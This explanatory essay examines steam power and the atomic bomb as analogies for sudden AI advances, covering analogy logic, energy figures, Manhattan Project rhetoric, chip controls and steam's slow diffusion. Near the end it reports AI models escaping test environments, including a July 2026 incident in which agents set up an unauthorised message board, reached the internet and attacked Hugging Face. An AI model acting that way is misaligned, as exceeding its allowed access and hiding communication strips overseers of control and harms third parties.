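# Past energy and weapons transitions as analogies for sudden AI capability jumps

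## What is being compared when AI is likened to steam or the bomb?

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give one company or state a sudden advantage often argue from history, above all from the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Steam engines took more than a century to spread, and Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, describes the Industrial Revolution as coming in waves across the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The bomb took less than seven years, from the discovery of nuclear fission (the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus) in late 1938 to the United States' test in July 1945. Several scholars of AI policy study that period, according to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Scientists then knew that a bomb was possible in theory but had not yet built one, and these scholars think today's AI researchers are in a similar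 position with much more powerful systems.

The intervals for steam and fission measure different things. The century for steam is the time a working machine took to reach wide use. The seven years for fission are the time between a laboratory discovery and a first working device, and nuclear energy had hardly affected the wider economy by 1945. Much confusion about AI comes from comparing these two kinds of interval as if they were the same.

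### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* breaks an argument from analogy into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that a known case, the source, resembles an uncertain case, the target, in some accepted respects. The second is that the source has some further property. The conclusion is that the target probably has that property too, or a similar one.

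In the sentence "AI is like the bomb, so whoever gets it first will dominate", the bomb is the source and AI is the target. The shared properties are left unstated, but Hatz lists the ones writers usually have in mind: both technologies have peaceful and military uses, both could harm a whole society, and both set off competition between great powers. The inferred property is that the first owner dominates.

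The argument depends on the unstated premise that the United States dominated while it alone had the bomb, from 1945 to 1949. That premise could be false even if AI resembled the bomb in every other way.

According to the psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, an analogy requires that the same relations hold in both cases, whether or not the things themselves look alike. The fact that software does not explode is therefore no objection to comparing AI to the bomb. The more serious question is whether the shared properties have anything to do with the property being inferred. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases, or horizontal relations, from the links inside each case, such as cause and effect, which she called vertical relations. Two cases can have many similarities and still make a weak analogy because nobody has shown that those similarities produce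 the property at issue.

Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show the difference. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might well be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He had no evidence that moons or rotation give rise to life. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound similar in structure to morphine, and found that it made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effect, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann had a plausible causal link, since a drug's structure affects what it does in the body, and he could test his guess. Someone who predicts that the first owner of advanced AI will dominate may also have a plausible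 causal link, but cannot test the prediction beforehand.

The bomb's advantage may have come from scarcity, since a rival without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build the weapon, however well he understands it. Makrehchi points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once somebody releases their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If scarcity produced the bomb's advantage, the analogy fails for released models. It might still hold for models that need enormous computing power to train and whose developers keep the weights secret.

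John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, and a fair statement of the argument lists both. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison point to several differences: AI is digital and hard to detect, private firms do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has very few.

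People can also use an analogy to argue that a prediction is more probable, or only that it deserves investigation. "AI is like the bomb" can be reasonable grounds for a government to study what it would do if a rival pulled ahead, but not for staking its whole strategy on that event. Even the more modest use can mislead, because an analogy influences where people look. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the lines of the spectrum for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained the lines in a very different way.

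### Speed and concentration

Arguments that liken AI to steam or the bomb usually contain two predictions. The first is that a new capability will arrive quickly, and the second is that one actor will hold it alone, or nearly so, and will gain power from it. People who make these arguments often switch from one prediction to the other without saying so.

People who expect rapid AI progress often expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and each gain speeds the next. Many of these accounts end with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

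The extreme form of the concentration claim is that one actor could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to be safe from present and future attack.

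AI systems could become vastly more capable within a year while their developers sell access to anyone who pays, so a fast jump need not concentrate power. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that all the copies of an AI system taken together could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. She regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to the same guide, gives a reason. A technology is worth more the more widely its owners can deploy it, so a small group normally does better by selling or leasing it than by hoarding it. He allows that a single country or coalition may keep a technology to itself in wartime, which is when the United States built the bomb.

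Concentration can happen slowly, though it then takes longer to see. An actor that improves a little faster than its rivals every year will end up far ahead of them. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) make the related argument that electricity's spread through armed forces, which took decades, favoured the states that already had strong electrical industries.

The two predictions affect each other, which probably explains why they are so often made together. A six-month lead means little if capability doubles every ten years, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower. That figure holds only if the follower cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has.

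Copying and buying are part of diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users into wide use. Its pace varies widely, and Makrehchi gives centuries for writing and decades for the printing press. The pace also depends on the kind of technology. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts inventions in other fields. Steam, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Ding and Dafoe add that a general-purpose technology has many different uses as well as many users. A screw, by contrast, is used in almost every industry, but always to fasten things together.

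Diffusion is slow mainly because it depends on inventions in other fields. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after factories rebuilt their whole power system so that each machine had its own motor, which also depended on better machine tools and electrical storage.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI already meets all three conditions for a general-purpose technology. Five years earlier, Ding and Dafoe said that it plausibly does. Nuclear weapons do not come close to meeting them. If the classification is right, steam and electricity are better guides than the bomb to how AI will spread through an economy. The classification is less informative about sudden advantages, because it applies to the technology as a whole and not to each application. Electricity took decades to transform navies, yet one electrical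 invention, the wireless telegraph, gave commanders a new way to coordinate a battle fleet. A single application of AI might likewise arrive fast and stay in few hands while the rest spread slowly.

### Five quantities

Steam and the bomb can be compared on five quantities, each of which historians can at least estimate for past cases. Saying that either one "changed everything" does not provide a way to compare them.

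1. The size of the jump on a stated measure. The measure matters because one invention can be a huge advance in energy per kilogram and a small one in cost. Where there is an earlier trend, the size can also take the form of years: how many years of progress at the old rate did the new technology deliver at once?
2. The time from demonstration to a usable quantity. One bomb in a desert is not an arsenal, and a single pumping engine at a mine does not make an industrial economy.
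3. The length of the lead, meaning the time between the first actor's having a capability and the second's matching it. While the lead lasts, the first actor has a monopoly.
4. How far the capability converts into political or economic power. A weapon that its owner dares not use may win few concessions.
5. How long that power lasts. It can outlive the monopoly, if the first actor used the time to entrench itself, or it can drain away while the monopoly still stands.

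Speed depends on the size of the jump and the time needed to produce a usable quantity. Concentration depends on the size of the lead, how much of it converts into power, and how long that power lasts. A large value for one of these does not guarantee a large value for the next, so a state might hold a monopoly for several years and gain very little from it. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage would require almost complete conversion, lasting long enough that no rival could recover.

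### The energy in a kilogram

The choice of measure makes the most difference when comparing coal with uranium. Burning coal and detonating TNT, a conventional high explosive, are both chemical processes. They rearrange the outer electrons of atoms into a state of lower energy and release the difference. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, explains that these processes leave the nuclei at the centres of the atoms unchanged. Fission rearranges the protons and neutrons inside the nucleus. The forces between those particles are vastly stronger than the forces between atoms, so rearranging them can release far more energy.

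| Material and process | Energy released per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Coal, burned in air | about 31 million joules |
| TNT, detonated | about 4.2 million joules |
| Uranium-235, every nucleus split | about 73 trillion joules as explosive yield; about 82 trillion in all |

The coal figure is converted from the 8.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram in the Smyth Report. The other two come from *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons, which equates the explosion of 1,000 tons of TNT with 4.18 × 10¹² joules and with the complete fission of 57 grams of material. Dividing the energy by 0.057 kilograms gives 7.3 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram. Counting atoms gives a similar figure, 8.2 × 10¹³ joules, since each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴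 nuclei. The explosive yield is lower because some of the energy escapes or is released later, as the fission products decay.

Uranium-235 yields about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT and 2.4 million times as much as coal. These ratios are upper limits for a real weapon, because only about 2.5 pounds of material undergoes fission in a 20-kiloton bomb, and the bomb also contains material that doesn't fission, a casing and machinery. In 1945, a finished bomb yielded thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

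Coal releases about seven times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but it makes a poor explosive because it has to draw oxygen from the air and burns slowly, whereas an explosion needs a very rapid release in a small space. The steam engine did not increase the energy in a kilogram of coal. People had long burned coal for heat, and the engine let them turn part of that heat into motion. The atomic bomb, by contrast, was an enormous jump in energy per kilogram of fuel, but steam did far more to change how people worked and what they produced.

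## Who has used these comparisons, and to argue what?

In 2023, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, published a catalogue of at least fifty AI analogies. Hatz mentions that they include fire, climate change, the human brain and first contact with aliens. Nuclear weapons now seem to be the most popular comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press.

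People who agree on the comparison can still disagree about what to do. Some use the atomic bomb to warn of catastrophe, some to call for a race, and some to argue for international control. Electricity and the Industrial Revolution appear more often in arguments that things will go well, though they can also serve as warnings. Some of these arguments depend on AI arriving quickly, some on one actor holding it alone, and some on neither.

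### Warnings

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They compared the size of the dangers but did not predict how AI would develop. Elon Musk went further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from a security research centre at Stanford University, accepts that AI needs an urgent response but objects to likening it to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It proposes nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison.

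Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* gives a more developed warning about the instability of a race. It begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and in 1953 compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Game theorists often paired this image with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects would do best if both kept silent, yet each gains by betraying the other. Rivals who face that choice many times can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks this is how the Cold War became stable.

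He doubts that AI will, because it has changed so much within a few months. He prefers an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, since both would burn, but either can make an accident more likely. This argument depends on speed and does not require either side to have a monopoly. Two evenly matched rivals may be in more danger than a leader and a distant follower.

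The warnings of the 1940s are hard to judge as predictions. Within days of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, then editor of *The Nation*, wrote that humanity's end was only a matter of time unless a strong international body took control of the bomb. No such body exists, and no nuclear war has happened. *The Nation*'s *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* points out that if she is right, nobody may survive to confirm it.

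Energy transitions can also serve as a warning. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a 2023 paper by the historian Matthew Lowenstein that compares humans facing superintelligence with horses after the arrival of engines. Horses flourished while people needed them, but once machines could do their work, the number on American farms fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974. Lowenstein thinks that industrial technology took centuries to replace the horse and that powerful AI would probably replace humans in less than a decade.

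Ferguson's figures for Britain complicate the comparison with steam. The number of horses rose from roughly 1.3 million in 1811 to 3.3 million in 1911, as steam spread, and then fell to 1.9 million by 1924. Steam probably made work for horses at first, since goods had to be hauled to and from the railway, and the decline came with the internal combustion engine. A technology can therefore raise demand for a kind of labour for a hundred years before a later one destroys that demand. This makes steam itself a somewhat reassuring precedent, but it also means that good early employment figures cannot rule out Lowenstein's outcome.

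### A new Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to win the race to advanced AI. The US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called that race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems would take over AI research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought a modest lead could then decide military superiority, so the American government would end up running the superintelligence project. Bostrom and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have also argued that a short lead might be enough.

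This argument depends on both speed and concentration. When both hold, even an enormous programme may be better than losing. Some physicists reasoned this way in 1939. Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it because Szilard thought Einstein's name would attract more attention. The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be building them. Germany never came close to building one, and Gibbons reports that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret.

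The false alarm shows how a race can start on a mistaken estimate of the rival, which is a danger when two governments can see little of each other's AI work. It does not refute the case for racing, because Szilard could not have known how badly the German effort would go, and a government that waits for certainty may wait too long.

The Manhattan Project is a poor example of keeping a lead by secrecy, because Soviet spies got into it. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the project in 2022 and, according to Hatz, concluded that an AI project with equally tight security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, so rival teams would stay close behind. Ord inferred that a developer who puts off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, counting on a secure lead, would probably have very little time to do it.

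It is also unclear which features of the Manhattan Project its admirers want to copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the project's cost at 0.4 per cent of American GDP and describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" as already underway, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. These match the original in ambition, but the original was a secret government programme with one customer, while today's AI companies compete with each other and sell what they make. A government could match the original's spending without gaining a monopoly.

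### Borrowed institutions

Others cite government oversight of nuclear technology after 1945 as a model for AI. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, made a similar proposal. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another proponent. Altman has also suggested a domestic regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear power plants.

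The better proposals start from a physical resemblance between advanced chips and bomb materials, which are both scarce. Few factories can make the chips, and a developer needs great numbers of them to train the largest AI models. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) copies Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to offer countries nuclear technology if they gave up weapons. Member states would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to non-members.

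Critics object that AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. Chips give off no radiation, and once somebody releases a model's weights, others can run the model without training it. Sastry and colleagues, who have worked out chip controls in the most detail, acknowledge both problems. Even the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. But Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear treaties in 2023, thought that checking an AI treaty could become only about as hard as checking those treaties was, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Who is right depends largely on whether dangerous AI will keep needing large numbers of chips, because hardware controls will become less effective if methods that need fewer chips spread.

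A club of advanced states that controls the chips also faces a political objection, because other countries may see it as an attempt to keep an advantage, much as Soviet leaders saw the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like.

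### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction from nuclear history. Neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating attack in return, and that prospect deterred both. Their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is meant to deter a state from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence.

1. A state starts a project that could put its AI far ahead of everybody else's. Its rivals lose whichever way this goes. If the project succeeds, the state can threaten their survival, and if the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger.
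2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to act before the project succeeds.
3. They also have the means. They could secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre through its computers, or bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy.
4. Every state can work this out in advance, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

They believe this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

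The scheme assumes that the first owner of superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon to wreck a country's power and water systems. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape retaliation, perhaps because its AI had found the enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or had built a working missile defence. They suggest that a sole owner of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

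The parallel with mutual assured destruction is looser than the name suggests. In the nuclear version, both sides already have the weapon and threaten to use it after an attack, whereas in the AI version a state strikes first to stop its rival from getting the weapon at all. Preventive attacks are closer precedents, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention two proposals. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government thought seriously in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries built their arsenals.

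The threat also works only if rivals notice the project in time. A huge new data centre takes years to build and is hard to hide. But if the decisive gain came within a few weeks, from better software in an existing data centre, a rival might learn of it too late. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is therefore more convincing for a slow, visible race than for a sudden jump, even though a sudden jump would be most likely to create a monopoly.

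### Electricity, jobs and reassurance

Reassuring comparisons with history are mostly about jobs. Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Ferguson quotes, grants that new technology always puts some people out of work. He thinks the gains outweigh these losses, because some of the remaining workers become more productive and better paid, new businesses appear, and lower prices leave consumers with money to spend elsewhere. Throughout American history, including the transitions to steam and electricity, technological advance has not by itself raised national unemployment.

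This is a strong record, and anyone who predicts mass unemployment has to explain why AI would be different. They usually argue that AI can substitute for thinking in general, so it also gets better at whatever job a displaced worker trains for next. Ferguson adds that although cash machines, the standard example of a false alarm, did not put bank tellers out of work, smartphones probably did.

Even if Ip is right about jobs, a country with full employment can still fall far behind a rival. Ding and Dafoe use electricity to argue that the balance of military power can shift over decades. Hendrycks and colleagues think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the danger to national security. Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, also complains that people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification by reflex. He prefers a comparison with the early nuclear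 age because he sees brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions in both periods.

Altman has used the Industrial Revolution in the opposite way. In a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, he said that AI could be like a new Renaissance or a new Industrial Revolution "of upheaval and disarray". Kampmark (2026), in *Waffling at the UN*, asks why those should be the only choices. Altman and Ip can both be right about the same history, because Altman presumably had in mind the people who lived through the change, whereas Ip counts jobs across a whole country over a long time.

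### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

Academic work on the comparison has been more cautious than the speeches. In a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan studied how the American government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They asked how well each approach preserved American leadership, supported peaceful uses and reduced the risk of catastrophe, and how it dealt with commercial interests. Because they compared four cases, they could see which problems recur and were less likely to mistake a peculiarity of the bomb for a general rule.

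Later writers looked more closely at the 1940s. Katja Grace wrote in 2015 about Szilard's attempts to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret, which had limited or ambiguous success. In a 2021 paper on the years 1944 to 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the bomb briefly led powerful people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the American monopoly. They also thought that secrecy had harmed deliberation within governments and trust between them. They acknowledged the weakness of their method, which relied on a single case and a possibly biased historical record.

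Some researchers borrow theory from the nuclear age without relying on a particular episode. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner. Most scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because much of AI is not a weapon.

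Hatz brought this literature together in her 2025 review. She searched two large databases of scholarship, a preprint server and the web for work in English that paired AI with nuclear terms, and then followed up the reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and had to draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. She also excluded arguments for merely extending existing treaties to military AI. This left 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address:

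- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it;
- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a country.

She mainly concludes that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted for AI. It also supplies cautionary lessons, including some from the differences, since a government can learn about software by finding out why the IAEA would struggle with it. And it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international monopoly.

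This is a good answer to critics who think that listing differences is enough to reject the analogy. But it mainly supports using the analogy to make policy, and gives little support to using it for forecasts. A policymaker can learn from the IAEA's failures without believing that AI resembles uranium, but anyone who predicts that the first owner of advanced AI will dominate still needs to identify a cause that the two cases share. The 43 works also don't show how many scholars find the comparison useful. Hatz looked for people who had drawn lessons from it, which would have excluded most critics who thought there was nothing to learn.

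She also noticed that the earlier works concentrate on the 1940s, while more recent ones look at later treaties and inspections. The choice of period affects the conclusion, because a writer who starts in 1939 sees a race to be first, and one who starts in 1957 sees two armed rivals trying to avoid a war.

### The dispute in 2026

Ferguson starts in 1957, the year Henry Kissinger published *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Kissinger's difficulty was that threatening all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. The Cuban missile crisis nearly led to such a war five years later, and the superpowers eventually agreed to limit their arsenals. Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races today, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He wants the two governments to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control, which he thinks would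 also reduce the pressure on the companies to behave like mafias. His comparison depends on the rivals being roughly equal in strength, so it would lose most of its force if one country pulled far ahead.

An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September, which the news site Minval Politika published in Russian translation, argues against treating nuclear controls as a success to copy. There are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy predicted in 1963 would exist within a decade, but the treaty and its inspectors were often not the reason. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up largely because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. The essay also argues that the absence of nuclear war owes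 a lot to luck, especially in October 1962, when a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo against American ships.

These examples weaken the case for copying a treaty, but they may strengthen the case for controlling chips. If pressure from powerful states slowed the spread of the bomb more than inspection did, a country that controls the supply of advanced chips has the kind of leverage that worked. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed such an arrangement, in which only states with adequate regulation at home could own powerful chips. The *Foreign Affairs* essay raises the further difficulty that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Reports of AI models escaping from their test environments have alarmed Washington, but the reported escapes are remote from most people's lives and have so far done no large-scale damage.

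Gibbons assesses the analogy point by point and thinks it is right about the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people might use to do great harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. The comparison also fails on surety, the American military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard warheads closely, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as they can.

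Gibbons's example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, got onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that surety will be much harder for AI than for warheads. She still finds the comparison useful as a standard, because if these models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should be protected just as strictly.

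In an October podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Hatz's review gives them some support, since the most optimistic works it covers are those on domestic regulation. One of these, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), borrows from nuclear power the principle that developers must show that certain risks stay below set limits. This works without a treaty and does not depend on any view about how quickly AI will advance or who will reach advanced AI first.

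### Rhodes's book in the AI laboratories

Some people building AI learned their nuclear history from one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika translated, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends the book to employees and has compared himself to Szilard.

Szilard is an understandable hero for someone in Amodei's position. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He saw the danger years before most of his colleagues and tried to keep the research quiet. Then, fearing a German bomb, he helped persuade the American government to build one. His life can support arguments both for slowing down and for racing ahead, so Amodei's comparison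 does not reveal which lesson Amodei draws. Recommending a book about worried physicists is also little evidence that it influenced decisions, since people who already worry about AI are likely to choose such a book.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) read the book to find out why scientists kept working on something they thought could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons eerily similar to those AI developers give now, and he concludes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, is extremely likely to be built. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws a nearly opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and are responsible for how they use it. Szilard's career suggests that this influence is greatest early on. His 1939 letter helped start the project, but the petition he organised in July 1945 to restrain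 the use of the bomb against Japan changed nothing.

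## How quickly did steam change what a state could do?

Steam power has no single date comparable to the first atomic test. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine for draining mines in 1712, but Britain still got more than half of its mechanical power from water and wind in 1830. Steam contributed most to British economic growth after 1850. Some of its military effects came much faster. In January 1841, one small steamship carried out operations on a Chinese river that no large sailing warship could have.

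### From the mine to the mill

Newcomen's engine worked at atmospheric pressure. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it and left a partial vacuum, and the air above pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. The cold water also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat, so the engine burned a great deal of coal.

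The Newcomen engine's heavy use of coal hardly mattered at coal mines, but it mattered a lot in Cornwall, where the owners of tin and copper mines had to bring coal by sea from Wales. *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) finds that by about 1775 Newcomen engines were the main means of draining coal mines and were roughly as common as water power in metal mines. Ironworks used fewer of them, and other industries almost none.

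Mine owners compared engines by their "duty", which *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) defines as the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. A kilogram of coal holds about 31 million joules, so an engine's duty can be converted into the share of the coal's energy that went into lifting water.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
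|---|---|---|
| Fifteen engines at Newcastle, average, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.1% |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 2.1% |
| Watt's established design | 26 | 3.0% |
| Best Cornish engines, 1821 | 47 | 5.4% |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 100 | over 11% |

The engineer John Smeaton made the Newcastle survey, which appears in William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). Smeaton then built a small model engine and varied one part at a time until he found the best proportions. His 1772 engine nearly doubled the duty earlier engines had reached, without changing the basic design.

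James Watt changed the design in 1769, when he patented a separate condenser, a cold vessel where steam from the cylinder condensed so that the cylinder itself could stay hot. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that Smeaton tested a Watt engine and found that it burned 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, half as much as his own best engine. Doubling the duty of Newcomen's design had taken sixty years, and Watt doubled it again in about ten. By that crude measure, his engine was a discontinuity of several decades.

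Watt's condenser made steam engines worth buying where coal was expensive, and the Cornish mines became his first important market. The early engines moved too unevenly to drive machinery, so mill owners preferred smoother waterwheels. By 1783 Watt had an engine that turned a shaft steadily. Saylor Academy's *Steam Power during the Industrial Revolution* counts 496 engines built by his firm, Boulton & Watt, up to 1800, of which 308 drove mill machinery. Historians dispute the total, but the shift from mines to mills is clear enough.

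High-pressure steam brought the next large gain. In a Cornish engine, a valve let in steam and closed early in the stroke. The trapped steam kept pushing the piston as it expanded, so the same coal did more work. High-pressure engines could also run without a condenser, which made them light enough to pull a train.

Watt's patent gave his firm a monopoly until 1800. The firm charged Cornish mines a third of what they saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine, and it refused to license the invention to local engineers who wanted to improve it. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, and the firm won the resulting lawsuit in 1799. The monopoly had made the partners rich, but when the patent expired a year later, the firm's orders from Cornish mines stopped completely.

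Nuvolari thinks that the patent held back progress, but Cornish engines did not improve in the first decade after it expired. Improvement resumed after 1811, when the mine managers began to publish a monthly report on each engine's performance. Richard Trevithick installed his high-pressure engine at about the same time and let anyone copy it. Average duty rose from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million in 1844.

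Other British engineers could read these figures, but many refused to believe them. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes how G. H. Palmer calculated in 1838, from the accepted theory of heat, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines had passed that figure by 1821. Most of the country still kept Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s, partly out of prejudice, but also because coal was cheap in Lancashire and textile mills had no suitable high-pressure boiler before the early 1840s.

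### Steam in the national accounts

The most widely used figures for the spread of steam come from the historian John Kanefsky. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reproduces them:

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Wind (horsepower) | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
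| 1870 | 2.06 million | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9.66 million | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam supplied about a fifth of Britain's industrial power in 1800, almost ninety years after Newcomen's first engine. Water power kept growing until at least 1870. Britain defeated Napoleon with a fleet of sailing ships and an economy that ran mainly on water, wind and muscle.

In 1978 the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated the "social saving" from steam in Britain, meaning the extra cost of producing the same output by the next best method. By his estimate, water and wind could have replaced every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 at a cost of only 0.2 per cent of national income. His count of eighteenth-century engines was too low, at 1,330 against a later estimate of 2,500, but doubling the saving would still leave it small.

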